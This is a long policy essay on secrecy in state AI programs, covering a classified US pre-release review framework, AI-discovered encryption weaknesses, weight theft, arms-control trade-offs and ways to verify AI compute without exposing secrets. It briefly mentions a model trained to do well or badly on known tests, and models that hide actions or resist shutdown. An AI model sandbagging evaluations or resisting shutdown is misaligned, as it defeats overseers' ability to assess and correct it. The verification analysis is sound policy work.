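The government has been much less open about how it reviews AI models that companies build. Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on June 2, 2026. Under that order, officials had 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The NSA director decides which models are above it.

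They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company with a new model can first ask whether the model is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, under rules on confidentiality and insider threats. The company and the government then choose which partners get early access, so that operators of hospitals, banks and power grids can fix weaknesses in their systems before hackers get a similar tool. The order rules out any reading that would create a mandatory license for AI models.

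White House officials finished the AI framework on time but declined to publish it. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that the threshold was classified but that the order had not classified the framework. Asked about this, an official said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." According to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026), only participating companies would get the details. Allied governments did not know whether they could qualify as trusted partners.

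Some of the contents leaked anyway. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. A person who knew about the briefing told Nolan that the administration had not defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk." Companies were to submit a model when it was nearly ready to launch. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the company's employees would have limited use of it.

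Models with openly released weights appear to be outside the framework. These include the Chinese models that worry US officials most, though a voluntary American review could hardly have covered them. American companies that release weights worry that customers will prefer closed models the government has reviewed.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's argument that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products and which customers got them first, without legislation or oversight from Congress or outside experts. Allen wants rigorous testing of frontier models, but the group objects that nobody outside the government can see how it does the testing.

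The government soon handed over 132 pages, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, but he thought they revealed the framework only "very partly." That month Protect Democracy and the government agreed to narrow the request to the framework's text, its legal authority, the list of trusted partners, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE. GOLD EAGLE seems to be the clearinghouse that the June order set up to find and fix software flaws.

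On October 30 the government refused to release any of the records, despite the September agreement (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, The Information). It had to supply an index, which lists each withheld record without revealing its contents (*White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, Bot Mutiny, 2026).

| Withheld record | Pages | Grounds the government gave |
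|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberation and legal advice |
| A draft executive order from May, covering legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The case for secrecy is stronger for some records than for others. A list of trusted partners would show hackers which organizations have early access to a powerful model, and the government says it drew the names from confidential customer lists. There is also a good case for keeping the hacking tests classified, although they were not part of the request. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them.

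Withholding the framework itself is harder to justify. In August an official described it as unclassified, yet the national security exemption applies only to properly classified information. Officials may have classified it later, which they can do under strict conditions, or perhaps only some passages are sensitive. If only some are, officials would normally release the rest, but the government says it cannot separate out anything fit to publish. It also says that disclosure could cause "grave damage," a phrase that falls between the standards for Secret and Top Secret.

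The government cited the confidentiality of advice and internal discussion, rather than national security, as its reason for withholding the legal authority. That confidentiality protects honest debate among officials, but it also keeps the public from learning what law lets the NSA decide which models are covered. Officials were apparently approving partners before they had finished the rules, since the earliest message naming trusted partners is from June 25, more than a month before the date on the framework. As of early November, there was no sign of a court ruling on any of this.

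Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime." Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger regulation, objected that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to conduct the reviews, "where it can be seen and questioned." Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of left and right called for the framework to be published, and argues that the secrecy favors the large companies that have read the rules.

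The claim that the framework is voluntary has looked weaker since December. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models and that the NSA examines them more thoroughly than the public knew. He does not name the models or say what happened to the companies. If his account is right, a system with no formal power to require a license has been stopping releases, and a developer outside the process has no rule to consult or decision to appeal.

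A non-secrecy pledge would not have prevented any of this, because reviewing models is different from building them. The framework is still a warning about what a declaration can leave out. The White House announced the framework's existence, purpose and deadline but kept its rules secret, much as the Air Force did with the B-21 and its stealth coating.

### An encryption flaw with no name

VandeHei reports that over the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing center about unexpectedly fast progress in mathematics that might help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. The administration asked the companies to pause it, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them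 did. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, reports that the NSA is considering tighter restrictions.

The secret held for months until December 2, when the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice the same day, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They may be compatible, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but readers had no technical details to judge by.

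Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) added in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. They do not affect the government's post-quantum standards, a newer kind of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to this encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

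They withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. The Rupture Brief points out that bitcoin owners cannot tell from the statement whether the flaws affect the mathematics behind bitcoin signatures.

The companies had to reveal something, because millions of organizations need to replace their encryption and will not do so without a reason. But attackers can also learn from the announcement that the flaws exist, that an AI model can find them and that the post-quantum standards are the wrong place to look. A rival with a strong model and plenty of chips now has good reason to search. Smyth's 1945 rules allowed for this kind of inference by including the question of what a competent scientist could deduce from the news that the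 project had worked.

Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This argument serves the companies' interests because it supports letting them continue, but it is also plausible, given that two companies found weaknesses independently. If rivals are likely to find the flaws anyway, withholding the methods gives defenders time to switch, though it may not be much. VandeHei thinks the government and the companies handled the matter well. That seems fair for their handling of the flaws, since they published what defenders needed. The months of private requests to stop research are harder to judge, because outsiders do not know what the NSA asked for or what it could have done to a company that refused.

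### Where AI differs from a bomber

The encryption case also shows the biggest difference between AI and the older precedents. The companies can keep their notes on the flaws secret, but the model that helped find those flaws could probably help find them again, so a thief who copied its weights would not need the notes.

Few earlier secrets could be stolen in as complete a form as model weights. The manual that Kampiles sold helped the Soviet Union understand what an American satellite could see, but did not give it a satellite. The Soviet Union took four years to test a bomb based on the stolen plutonium design, largely because it had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. Building a B-21 from a full set of stolen plans would still take years of work and an aircraft industry. A thief with suitable chips and a few competent engineers could be running a model within days of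 stealing its weights.

Declared programs have therefore survived leaks that a declared AI program might not survive. After Kampiles, the NRO could change its satellites and keep much of its advantage. An AI program whose best weights were stolen could train a better model, but it could not take back the stolen one. The precedents show that a state can announce a program and keep most of its contents secret for decades, but not that it can prevent even one complete theft, which is what securing weights requires. That is a reason to guard weights more tightly than a satellite manual, but hiding the program would not stop its staff from copying them.

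AI also needs more users than most secret weapons do. A few military crews fly a bomber, but a model loses much of its value if only a few cleared officials may use it. Each new user, however, adds to the risk of distillation.

Officials would have to revise what counts as secret far more often in an AI program than in a nuclear one. The implosion method was worth hiding for years, and warhead totals change slowly enough to publish once a year. A classification guide for AI written in January might, by September, cover methods that everybody knows and omit the ones that matter.

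Ownership is also less clear. The government paid for the bomb, the satellites and the B-21, and its officials decided what to say about them. In December 2026 two private companies decided what to reveal about their own discoveries, in close consultation with the government. If a state-backed program does its work inside such companies, the declaration should specify who decides what to reveal. Otherwise a company could withhold something for commercial reasons and let the public think the state required it.

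Finally, the public needs to know more about an AI model than about a weapon such as the B-21. Citizens lose little by not knowing the bomber's range, because the plane will not act on its own if its designers made a mistake, whereas an AI model might. The model's safety tests show whether it follows instructions, hides what it is doing or resists being shut down, and the people who live with the consequences have a strong claim to know the results. A government that copied its secrecy rules from a weapons program would probably classify those results along with the performance data.

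## What a public declaration gives to thieves and saboteurs

A government that declares an AI program hopes to calm its rivals, but their spies and military planners will read the announcement too. If the government names the site, they will know which place to spy on or attack. A suspicious rival may want more detail before it believes the declaration, and each extra fact could make an attack easier, so the government could end up less safe than if it had said nothing.

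Political scientists have studied this transparency-security trade-off mostly in arms control.

### When openness makes a deal unsafe

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models the problem mathematically with two states. One might secretly arm. The other watches it and can respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or building its own weapons. All these responses are expensive, so both states would gain from a deal in which the first does not arm and the second offers it better terms in their disputes.

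The state that might arm also decides whether to open itself to monitoring. If it stays closed, its rival must rely on spies and satellites. Inspections or voluntary reports raise the chance of catching a secret effort, but they may also reveal weaknesses that would help the rival in a war.

A deal works only if cheating does not pay. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, the first state keeps its promise if

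[p + d × (1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − c

Here p is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and d is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not succeeded. S is the value the deal creates, which the cheater loses if the rival finds out. G is how much better off the state would be with the new weapon than with a collapsed deal, and c is the cost of trying. If p = 10%, S = 10, G = 60 and c = 1, the rival has to detect at least 44 percent of unsuccessful attempts to deter cheating. If G is 80, the figure rises to 67 percent.

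Coe and Vaynman call the least monitoring needed to deter cheating the transparency requirement. The security requirement is the most monitoring a state can allow before its rival learns so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal. If spies and satellites alone meet the transparency requirement, the states can do without inspections. Otherwise, they can agree only when the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If monitoring revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, however much the states wanted the weapon.

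A non-secrecy pledge fits the model if cheating means running a hidden program. The fit is imperfect because a state that makes the pledge does not promise to stop building AI, and its declared program may still frighten the rival. The model also includes only the military harm from disclosure, whereas a state with an AI program has to worry about theft as well.

### Iraq, battleships and missiles

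Coe and Vaynman test the model on three rivalries that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

After the Gulf War of 1991, international inspectors tried to establish whether Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. They had reason to be suspicious, since Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons program until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Iraq suspended its programs by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections. The office that had concealed the weapons also protected Saddam, and he lived in the palaces that inspectors most wanted to search. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence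 of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships but not their armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. A civilian aircraft factory could quickly switch to making bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspections because some of its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and it did not want France to discover how little the British guarantee against a German attack was worth.

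Cold War talks in 1964 on freezing nuclear forces failed. Similar talks later succeeded because satellites could by then watch missiles in fixed silos. Mobile missiles were harder to watch, so in the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles limited where inspectors could go. At one missile factory, a sensor could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

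Coe and Vaynman chose these cases, and earlier scholars gave more weight to domestic politics, so the trade-off may not have decided each outcome. But the cases do show that governments can misjudge how severe the trade-off is. Soviet leaders, for example, accepted inspections after concluding that their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. Officials who say openness would endanger an AI program could have similar motives.

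### Why AI is a hard case

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use and how widely the technology spreads through the armed forces and the economy. A plant that enriches uranium looks much the same whether the uranium is for power stations or bombs, but inspectors can visit it without learning much about the country's tanks or aircraft. Cyber weapons are hard to tell from civilian software and are connected to many other systems, so inspectors would need deep access and would see much that had nothing to do with the agreement. States failed to agree on controls for almost every technology with this combination, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone," and they expect AI to end up there too.

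A chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues rejects proposals to inspect AI models the way the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants. To check a model's purpose, inspectors would probably need its algorithms, its training data and the plans for its use, so a state would have to reveal algorithmic secrets to prove its good intentions.

To verify a non-secrecy pledge, a rival has to find out only whether the state runs an undeclared frontier program, not whether its army uses the model. A huge new data center is easier to detect than military software. But if the state hides its program inside a commercial data center, the pledge becomes hard to verify, because outsiders would have to know what the chips were computing.

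A rival that believes the declaration may still want to be able to stop the program. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, discusses leaving AI facilities open to attack as a way to reassure rivals. He writes, "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will hold back from a bid for dominance if they know rivals can sabotage it, and they oppose fortifying data centers for that reason.

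Mueller points out that some protections do not force this choice. Spare capacity and the ability to identify who carried out a covert attack both make a program harder to cripple, and they don't threaten anyone. Protecting model weights from theft is probably another such measure, because a rival doesn't need to be able to copy a program's model to be confident that it could halt the program.

### What outsiders can already see

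How much a declaration gives away depends on what rivals would know without it. The research group Epoch AI tracks large AI data centers with commercial satellite images, building permits and company statements. Its database launched in November 2025 with 13 large American sites, which held about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the database's share at 46 percent as of December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence range of 30 to 79 percent.

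AI chips produce so much heat that most data centers need cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's researchers count the cooling units and fans, estimate how much heat this equipment can remove, and use that to estimate how much power the computers use. At a Google site in Omaha, they calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit. They expect their estimates of the computers' power use to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, however, they mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

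Images can also expose false or premature claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but images from that month show unfinished foundations. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site, where the company had been offered permits for 15. Commercial satellite images start at about $15 per square kilometer. If they show a building before its roof goes on, analysts may be able to estimate how many rows of computers it will hold.

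Satellite images are much less useful for finding an unknown site or showing what a finished one does. Epoch AI often cannot tell which company is using a data center. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A single building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, uses about 147 megawatts, so a purpose-built frontier data center would far exceed that threshold. A state could try to stay below it by spreading training over many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that developers are getting better at this.

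Chip sales provide another clue. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an analysis that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. The rest include enough chips with no known owner to fill a hidden data center. Intelligence agencies can also intercept communications and recruit informants, so they presumably know more than researchers who rely on public sources.

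### What each disclosure gives away

A thief wants to copy the model and usually needs the program to keep running, while a saboteur wants to slow or stop the program and can do so without reading any files. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first and then exploit their work. In that case, espionage would be a priority and sabotage could be counterproductive. A fact revealed by the declaration can therefore be valuable to a thief and nearly useless to a saboteur, or the reverse.

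When a state announces that its program exists, a thief learns that there is something worth stealing and a saboteur has a reason to start planning, but neither gains a way in. How officials describe the program may matter more than the fact that it exists. A rival is more likely to attack if it expects to be overpowered, so a minister who promises permanent dominance gives it a motive for sabotage. Mueller advises a leading state not to oversell what AGI could do for its military.

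**Site.** An address helps a saboteur far more than a thief, because a hacker can often work from another continent, while a missile strike requires a location. Rivals can usually find a very large data center themselves, but they may not know that it matters more than the others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity. A state that names its site singles out one of them. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in such openness, because a rival that can identify the projects it fears can leave ordinary data centers alone. That would spare the hospitals and businesses that depend on those data centers, but it would not protect the declared program.

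**Power use.** A rival can use a site's declared power use to estimate how many chips it has. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The figure is almost useless to a thief. A saboteur can use it to judge how important the site is, though analysts can often get a rough figure from the cooling equipment. Details of how electricity reaches the site would help a saboteur much more, and a rival does not need them to judge the program's size.

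Thieves and saboteurs can both use a list of suppliers, since tampered equipment may leak data or fail. Suppliers can also expose a hidden program, because data centers need many specialized components and the companies that make them may talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends using suppliers' statements and documents to find undeclared sites.

Publishing staff names mainly helps thieves recruit insiders. Mueller warns that a preventive attack could also target researchers, physically or through threats. The names do little to reassure a rival, which cares about what the program can do and who controls it.

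If the program announces that its newest model can do most AI research unaided, thieves learn that the weights are now worth a major operation, and saboteurs learn that they have little time left to act. Silence has dangers too. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection, argues that the greatest risk comes from a long period in which states do not know how far their rivals have got and may miscalculate. The program could reduce the danger of publishing by securing a new model before announcing its test results, though saboteurs would still learn how advanced the program was.

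### Where Kerckhoffs's principle stops

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of rules for military ciphers. One was that only the key should have to stay secret, not the design. Few people need the key, and an army can change it quickly. But an enemy will sooner or later capture a cipher machine that thousands of soldiers use, and replacing its design could take years.

Kerckhoffs's principle works well for encrypted weights, but it does not require a state to publish its designs. The NSA keeps the designs of some ciphers secret, which makes more work for attackers even if the ciphers would still be secure if their designs were published.

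The principle stops applying when the state has no equivalent of a key to change. The state cannot move a data center once a rival learns the address, and Epoch AI estimates that a site costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. It also cannot alter stolen weights to make the copy useless. A training method is an even harder case because the design itself is the secret, so anyone who fully understands the method already has it.

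Kerckhoffs was also concerned with enemies who wanted to read messages, not destroy the machine. Encryption does not stop a missile or restore a power supply. Navies publish photographs of their nuclear submarines but hide their patrol positions, which work rather like keys because they keep changing. A large data center stays in one place, like a missile silo, so its owner has to assume that the enemy knows where it is and rely on hardening, spare capacity or the threat of retaliation.

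### How much hiding reduces the risk

Hiding a program helps only if the rival does not find out about it. Suppose a thief has a 30 percent chance of success against a program it knows about and a 10 percent chance against one it does not, perhaps because it stumbles on the weights while looking for something else. If the rival has a 90 percent chance of discovering a hidden program, the overall risk is

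0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 10% = 28%.

Declaring the program would have carried a 30 percent risk, so hiding it lowers the risk by only two percentage points. These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the chance of discovery.

| Chance that the rival finds out | Risk of theft if the program is hidden | Reduction compared with declaring it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 2 points |
| 70% | 24% | 6 points |
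| 50% | 20% | 10 points |
| 20% | 14% | 16 points |
| 10% | 12% | 18 points |

A purpose-built frontier data center probably belongs near the top of the table. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, which is fast but still leaves plenty of time for someone to notice. If a rival has a 10 percent chance of discovering the program each month, the chance that it stays hidden for 22 months is

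0.9^22 ≈ 10%.

If the program were discovered late, the delay would still protect some of the methods developed early on. It would protect the weights less, since the most valuable version exists only near the end of training.

Hiding a program inside an existing commercial data center may reduce the risk only slightly, even though the program would be harder to discover there. Foreign spies already target the leading AI companies, whether or not they know of a state program at those companies, so the risk when a rival doesn't know of the program is higher than 10 percent. If it is 25 percent, and the rival has an even chance of finding out, hiding the program reduces the risk from 30 percent to 27.5 percent.

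A declared program can also be easier to protect, for instance because it can recruit security engineers openly and let more outsiders test its defenses. If the chance of discovery is 90 percent, declaring is safer only if these improvements bring the declared program's risk below 28 percent. If the chance is 20 percent, they have to bring it below 14 percent, which is much harder.

Sabotage needs a separate sum, because hiding a program may change what a rival wants to do. Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of sabotaging a declared program and a 15 percent chance of sabotaging a hidden one that it discovers, because it takes the secrecy as a sign of hostile plans. With a 90 percent chance of discovery, the hidden program faces a risk of

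0.9 × 15% = 13.5%,

which is well above 5 percent. Hiding would reduce the risk of sabotage only if the chance of discovery were below one in three. American officials' reading of Iraq's obstruction gives some support to the idea that concealment makes a rival more hostile, but nobody knows how strong the effect would be for AI. If a rival would be just as willing to attack a declared program, hiding it would always reduce the risk of sabotage, though only slightly when discovery is likely.

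## Checking a declaration without exposing the assets

A state that declares an AI program wants its rivals to believe the declaration is accurate and complete. Inspectors can test its accuracy by counting chips and examining records at the declared sites, but they cannot confirm there that it is complete, because the state may have a hidden program somewhere else.

Inspectors can verify everything a state declares and still miss what it hides, as happened in Iraq. During the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared at its Tuwaitha research center and found nothing missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same center. Inspectors discovered the extent of the work only after the 1991 Gulf War, and the agency then sought wider powers to look for undeclared activity.

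*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the problem in a similar way. For declared computing, inspectors check that the models came from the training the state described and have the properties it claims, such as a particular test result. To rule out undeclared computing, they have to account for everything the known data centers did and make sure nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips. A state can lie about its model's test scores without breaking a non-secrecy pledge.

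### How a device can check a warhead

Arms control experts have worked for decades on a similar problem. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead, but the owner cannot allow close measurements because radiation readings can reveal its design.

In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed a Russian delegation one solution, a type of system called an information barrier. They put a closed container holding a real weapon component in front of radiation detectors. A computer in a shielded box worked out whether the object contained plutonium, whether it was weapons-grade and whether there was more than an agreed amount. The visitors saw the results only as red or green lights.

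The owner has reason to worry that the box contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspector has reason to worry that it shows green whatever is in front of it. In a joint project that began in 2007, Britain and Norway designed a simple barrier together so that each could examine every part. Another safeguard is to build several identical devices and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take home and dismantle. The owner keeps the used devices in case they still contain secret data.

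In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check a warhead without ever recording the secret. Neutrons pass through the object and strike detectors that the owner has secretly preloaded with counts. Suppose a genuine warhead would let about 300 neutrons through to one detector and 450 to another. The owner preloads them with 700 and 550, so both should finish near 1,000. If a fake lets 400 neutrons through to the first detector, its total rises to 1,100. The excess of 100 is about three times the normal random variation of 32. Inspectors who see about 1,000 at every detector learn only that the object matches a genuine warhead.

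To stop the owner from loading the detectors to suit a fake, the inspectors randomly choose which set to use on the object and which to use on a warhead they already trust, such as one they picked from a deployed missile. Researchers later tested the method on arrangements of aluminum and steel cubes. No treaty is known to have used such a device to confirm warheads, so it has had little testing against a state determined to cheat. A passing result also covers only the object tested, and the owner may have more warheads hidden elsewhere.

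### Checking one data center

A check on AI computing can also use the jointly examined device and the random choice. Suppose a state declares a data center with 100,000 chips and says that for 90 days it used them only to train one model. The procedure below combines methods from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The numbers are invented.

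1. Inspectors count the chips, seal the racks and install cameras so that nobody can move chips unseen. The site has 100,000 × 24 × 90 = 216 million chip-hours to account for.
2. As the model trains, the operator saves checkpoints and logs the code and data used between them. Taps on the network cables record samples of the traffic between chips, and meters record power use. All these records stay in encrypted storage on site.
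3. The operator gives the inspectors a cryptographic hash of each checkpoint and log. A hash is a short string that works like a fingerprint. Changing the file would change the hash, but the inspectors cannot reconstruct the file from it.
4. Only then do the inspectors pick some stretches of the training at random. A small computer cluster, which both sides have examined and help to guard, loads the checkpoint from the start of each stretch, repeats the work and compares its result with the next checkpoint.
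5. The cluster compares the logs with the recorded traffic, adds up the work they describe, and subtracts it from what the chips could have done with the power they used.
6. The inspectors see whether the stretches passed and what share of the chip-hours has no explanation. The weights, code, training data and methods stay hidden.

The random choice makes faking records risky. If the operator has faked one stretch in 100 and the inspectors check 300, the chance that they pick at least one fake is

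1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

If the run is divided into 30,000 stretches of a little over four minutes each, repeating 300 of them takes 1 percent of the original computing, enough to occupy 1,000 chips for 90 days. Repeating 300 shorter stretches would take less computing, but dividing the run more finely would leave more checkpoints to store and guard.

Small gaps in the accounts matter too. If the cluster cannot explain 5 percent of the chip-hours and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the gap is large enough for

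10,800,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 operations.

Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10^26 operations. A state that hid about a sixth of that amount every 90 days would pass the threshold in about 19 months, so inspectors have to keep a running total of unexplained computing hours across checks.

A state could also lie about efficiency. If it says its chips run at 30 percent of their theoretical speed when they actually reach 40 percent, it can finish the declared work in three-quarters of the time and use the rest for something else. Nobody yet has a reliable way to estimate the best speed a given job could reach, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists as an open research problem. The paper also lists the problem of detecting code or data designed to fool the repeat test. Chips add numbers in varying orders, which makes tiny differences in the results, so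 the cluster has to tolerate these differences without letting deliberate changes pass.

If a site only runs finished models, inspectors may not need to see any code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The slow connections can carry text answers but not the constant updates that chips exchange in a large training run. This limit would also slow the theft of the weights, much like the cap on outbound data in the SL5 draft.

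### The device as a way in

The strictest security officials would object to letting a rival help design equipment that reads the traffic between AI chips. Their worry is justified, because a network tap with a hidden transmitter or a cluster with a deliberate flaw could expose both the weights and the training methods. The SL5 draft also permits no connection from the most sensitive network to any outside system.

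The check can work on an isolated network if the equipment stays inside and sends out almost nothing. Reporting 300 separate passes or fails takes about 40 bytes. If a compromised device hid stolen text in those results once a quarter, it would need 50 quarters, or more than 12 years, to leak a 2-kilobyte page. But a single valuable setting might fit in one report, so combining the results into one pass or fail would be safer. The host also has to set the reporting time in advance, because a device could send information by reporting a little early or late.

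These limits help only if information can leave the equipment solely through the report. The host therefore needs to shield the equipment, control who services it and keep its storage when the inspectors leave. The inspectors need evidence that the host has not tampered with the equipment. Both sides have to trust the chips inside, which may come from suppliers that the other side could influence. Researchers do not yet have a proven way to scan a finished chip to confirm that its layout matches the published design.

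*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) adds that answers that look harmless individually can reveal sensitive information in bulk. A long series of passes and fails may show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival that combines them with power readings, satellite images and job advertisements might infer when the next model is due. It can also store the answers and analyze them years later with better AI. Daley calls for "filterability", meaning that the equipment should separate the answer from everything else and the inspected state should be able to confirm what the inspectors collected and kept. He considers this unproven against a state adversary.

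A state that makes the pledge on its own could begin with the least intrusive checks, such as chip counts, and postpone network taps until its engineers trust them. Rivals would learn less, but the state would not have to risk exposing its weights through an untested device.

### What engineers have built

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* groups the possible checks into six layers, each of which could eventually give separate evidence. The table shows the state of each layer as of 2025.

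| Layer | What it would do | What was ready in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Log what each chip does for confidential analysis | Some features are common, but determined states could probably get around them |
| Network taps | Compare traffic between chips with the declared work | The taps and the analysis both need development |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Estimate the total computing and compare it with the declared total | The analysis and tamper-proof enclosures need development |
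| Whistleblower programs | Let staff report violations confidentially | States could start soon |
| Interviews | Reveal inconsistencies between staff accounts | States could start soon |
| National intelligence | Look for violations through spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Agencies already do this |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also reports that most technical methods need years of work. The most promising device it describes is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, takes snapshots of the chip's memory and compares them with the declared job. A protective case could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. One version might take less than two years to design and test, and engineers could add it to existing chips. Until such devices exist, inspectors can often compensate with more physical access.

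A prototype from November 2026 addresses the narrower problem of proving that a particular model gave a particular answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system in which a developer first commits to a set of weights and can then attach to each answer a cryptographic proof (a zkSNARK) that those weights produced it. Users can check the proof without seeing the weights. According to Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026), the system handled 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip in a test with Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters.

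Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the computational overhead of the proofs at 70 to 95 times. If a state's program proved one answer in 1,000, chosen at random after it had given them all, the proofs would add only 7 to 9.5 percent to its computation. Inspectors could then be fairly confident that the model in use was the one the state had tested and declared. They would still not know how the program trained that model, or whether it was running a different model elsewhere.

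No government or company seems to have publicly demonstrated the full data center check on a frontier training run. A state that declared a program now could offer inspections, interviews and perhaps a few cryptographic proofs, but it would be premature to promise a device to verify a whole training run confidentially.

### Looking for undeclared programs

Inspectors are more likely to find a hidden program by tracking chips than by searching for buildings. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record them at the factory and check later that they are still where their owners say. Inspectors could also estimate the location of new chips designed to answer signals from servers around the world. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometers of the server. Inspectors could confirm which country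 a chip is in without learning the address, which would help a state that wanted to hide the site's location from saboteurs.

Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could make another device answer for it from a different location. The chips already in use are a bigger problem, because nobody kept a complete record of them when they left the factory, and outside analysts cannot trace millions of them.

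Staff may reveal what chip records miss. Suppose 500 people know about a hidden program, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.995^500 ≈ 92%.

With only 50 people, the chance that at least one reports a violation falls to 22 percent. These figures are guesses, and fear or loyalty may keep a whole group silent. Still, they suggest that whistleblower programs would work better against a large project than against a small team using AI agents to do most of the research.

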